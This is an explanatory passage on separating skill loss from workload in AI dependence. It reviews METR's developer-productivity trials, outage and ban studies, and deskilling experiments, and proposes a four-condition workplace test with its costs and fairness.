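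Workers' statements about needing AI are also doubtful because people can be wrong about whether it speeds them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial that first drew wide attention to this problem. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They wrote the list before the toss, so access to AI could not affect which tasks they chose, as it does in ordinary work.

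Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% and 38%.

The programmers knew their code better than the AI did, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They used the tools of early 2025, mostly on one task at a time, so the 19% slowdown can't be used to predict the effect of today's agents. The gap between belief and measurement still matters, because a programmer in this trial could have sincerely said that she needed AI to keep up when it was slowing her down.

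Some participants found work with AI less effortful, which could explain why they liked a tool that slowed them down. Domenic Denicola, who completed 19 items for the trial, made a game of trying to get the agent to do everything when he had repetitive tests to write. He found this more fun than writing the tests himself, but he doesn't think it was faster. Screen recordings showed that participants were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time when they could use AI. Their work may have been less intense as well as slower, but nobody measured strain.

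The recordings may also have affected the comparison. Denicola writes that he stayed off other websites because someone was always watching. If programmers normally lose more time to distraction when they work without AI, the trial made that work look faster than it usually is.

Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks, but not exactly how much the programmers built for each. On tasks with AI, the programmers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work, so some of the extra time might have gone into doing more. But the programmers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

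### The follow-up that people didn't want to join

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

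Both results are consistent with no effect. METR believes AI was probably, by early 2026, saving developers more time than these results suggest, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

| What went wrong | Effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI | Probably too small |
| 30% to 50% of developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand | Probably too small |
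| Pay fell from $150 an hour to $50 | Probably too small, because more people refused or withheld tasks |
| Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI | Too small if these were the slowest tasks |
| Developers worked on something else while an agent ran | Could be too small or too large |

Withholding tasks from a trial can greatly reduce the time saving it measures. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the rest, so her total falls from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 12 with AI, a saving of only 14%. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2.

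The argument assumes that people who expect a large saving get one, and in the first trial they didn't. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, partly checks this assumption with the follow-up's data. On tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, it cut their time by 12%, compared with 5% on other tasks. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference, so the true gap may be smaller.

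TFD then assumed that half the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the biggest gainers in the data. This raised the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. The calculation illustrates how much selection could matter but can't correct for it, because nobody observed the missing tasks.

Lower pay makes the selection problem worse because $50 may not make up for the tedium of working by hand when $150 would. The lower rate may also have changed who joined in ways unrelated to AI, and the direction of that bias is unclear.

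Task times are hard to measure when agents work in parallel with their users. Suppose an agent works alone for 40 minutes of a one-hour task while its user does something else. If she records the full hour, AI looks slower than it was for her. If she records only the 20 minutes she spent on the task, she may leave out the time it took to remember where she was. And if she spends the 40 minutes on a task she must do by hand, interruptions from the agent slow that task down, which makes AI look faster by comparison.

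Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, concludes from the refusals that developers are "so reliant on AI that they won't work without it". They may be, but the refusals don't show what kind of reliance this is. The developers chose their own open-source tasks and were paid $50 an hour, so no manager's target forced them to work at AI speed. Disliking the slower way of working is enough reason to decline. The task that takes 20 hours without AI may also have taken 20 hours in 2021, and the trial did not compare anyone's current unaided speed with their speed before AI.

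### METR's other measurements

The two trials concern time per task, but what people would lose without AI also depends on which tasks they would drop. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour without AI. She used to write four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

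Without AI, her new day's work would take 12 hours, or 50% more time than she has. If she could go back to four documents and four pull requests, the loss would depend on how much the extra pull requests were worth. METR assumes for illustration that the value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests, in which case it would fall from 5.7 to 4, or by 29%. If her employer insisted on the new workload, she would need four hours of overtime. Being without AI can therefore look like a moderate loss or a crisis, depending on whether her workload can shrink.

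A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) suggests that many people use AI for lower-value tasks. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI in early 2026, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR warns that these answers may be too high, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

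The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and some people offered more than their estimated salary. The figure is also a poor measure of dependence because it mixes all four meanings of the word. For example, the employee with 32 tasks would pay a good deal to avoid a 67-hour week, even if she had forgotten nothing.

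Activity records have a similar problem. METR (2026) estimated from the transcripts of seven members of its own technical staff that coding tasks done with AI would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. A high figure doesn't mean someone has lost skill, because she might never have taken on most of those tasks without AI.

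The newest design avoids both refusals and withheld tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used one of two randomly assigned Claude models and had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with the stronger model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task, neither group could take on extra work. But everyone also had AI, so the pilot measures the value of a better model and can't show how well people work without AI.

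### When AI goes away

An outage or a ban removes AI even from people who would refuse to give it up, but the workload is rarely held fixed during such events.

In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, workers still did better during outages of the AI assistant than before they had it. This is the clearest evidence that using AI can build skill. Nobody held the workload constant, but workers couldn't protect their figures by choosing easier chats. Users may learn less from a coding agent that returns a finished program than from an assistant that suggests replies.

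In June 2026, an American export control order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua followed 297 developers who had used it. The share of their pull requests that named the model fell from 82% before the order to under 1% during the suspension, and was only 27% after access returned. The developers showed little sign of trouble without it, opening 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension compared with 4.8 before the model came out. The share merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error.

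These developers could switch to the next-best model, and most did. They had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time for skills to fade or for managers to raise targets. They chose their own work, so the workload was not fixed, although the type of work hardly changed. The episode suggests that a firm with a second supplier may be little affected by losing its first, but it can't show what would happen if all AI became unavailable.

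Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 came closer to a full withdrawal. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people also used software that gets around blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from regaining access. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

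Kreitmeir and Raschky could count what programmers produced but not how much work was expected of them, so the workload was neither held constant nor known. ChatGPT was only four months old, so programmers had had little time to lose skills. Their output may have dropped for two days because they put work off while they looked for a way around the ban.

#### Skill after using AI

A Polish study of colonoscopy is the most widely cited evidence that professionals lose skills after using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that began using an AI system for spotting bowel growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% in the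 three months after.

The workload changed at the same time. The study included 795 colonoscopies before the system arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or more hurried. Even with AI, they found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had previously found unaided. Such systems usually raise detection in trials, so something else may have changed too, such as the mix of patients. Lost skill remains a plausible and serious explanation, but this study can't separate its effect from that of a heavier workload.

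Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin held the workload constant in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment with 52 mostly junior programmers. All completed the same exercises with a code library they hadn't used before, and half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a later quiz without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did not finish the exercises significantly faster.

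A heavier workload can't explain this difference, so the experiment is better evidence of skill dependence than the colonoscopy study. But it concerns a skill that people failed to acquire in a single session, so it provides little evidence about whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

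### A test that crosses AI access with workload

A firm can separate the two kinds of dependence by varying AI access and workload independently, which gives four conditions. The table shows how many hours the employee in the earlier example would need in each condition if she kept working at the same intensity.

| | Old workload (21 tasks) | New workload (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 27.6 hours | 42 hours |
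| Without AI | 44.1 hours | 67.2 hours |

If the firm tested her only with the new workload, it would find that she needs 25 extra hours without AI. With the old workload, she needs 44.1 hours, only about two more than a normal week. To identify lost skill, the firm must compare those 44.1 hours with the 42 she needed before AI, which requires earlier records of similar tasks. Without such records, the firm can measure how fast she works without AI now but can't tell whether she was ever faster.

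The condition with AI and the old workload shows that the tool would have cut her week by about 14 hours if nobody had given her more to do.

Without AI, the worker should finish about 20 tasks in a 42-hour week whether her list has 21 tasks or 32. If people with the longer list finish 23, they have either worked harder or done the tasks less carefully. Ratings of mental demand and a quality check would help tell which, and would show how much pressure the longer list creates by itself.

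Each condition should last about two weeks, and the order should be random. Some people will be slow in their first days without AI because they are out of practice. If time per task falls from 2.1 hours back to 2.0 by the second week, the slowdown came from lack of practice, which is easy to fix. All four conditions should exclude AI-only tasks.

The problems with METR's follow-up suggest further rules. Someone other than the participants should list the tasks before the draw, so nobody can hold back the tedious ones. The firm should count unfinished tasks instead of dropping them. It should also ask people either to work on one task at a time during the test or to log when they switch.

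#### What it costs

Detecting a small loss of skill takes a large number of tasks. If the standard deviation of task times is half their average, a firm needs about 1,650 tasks done by hand, and as many comparable ones from before AI, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% slowdown. At 20 tasks a week, the tasks done by hand would take one person more than 80 weeks. That person would complete 12 more tasks a week with AI, so the firm gives up about 1,000 tasks.

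Detecting a 20% slowdown takes only about 120 tasks, or roughly seven weeks of one person's work. Most firms should therefore look for large losses and accept that they will miss small ones. METR points out that trials without AI will also become more burdensome as the extra effort of working by hand grows.

METR suggests asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random so that they answer seriously. The simplest test a firm could run is to ask this question twice, once for the present workload and once for the old one. If an employee wants $2,000 to give up AI at her present 32 tasks a week but $300 at her old 21, most of her dependence comes from the workload. The remaining $300 covers lost skill and dislike of working without AI, and only a test of her work can separate the two.

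#### Whether it is fair

Someone given 32 tasks and no AI can't finish them, so the firm should cap her hours at 42 and promise that unfinished work won't count against her, though that promise removes some of the pressure the condition is meant to create. The firm can also leave this condition out, because the other three conditions and records from before AI are enough to show how much of the shortfall comes from workload and how much from skill. A single day of practice tasks can then give a rough idea of how people respond to a list they can't finish.

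Participation should be voluntary, but people who fear they have lost a skill have the most reason to decline. The firm should report how many refused and ask them why, with answer options that match the four meanings of dependence. As with the surveys and logs, an outside body can hold the individual results.

This test is too risky for some work. A hospital shouldn't switch off a system that helps doctors find cancers just to see what they miss. Instead, it can have the doctors review recorded examinations without AI, with a short list on one day and a long list on another, and compare their answers with what specialists found in the same recordings.
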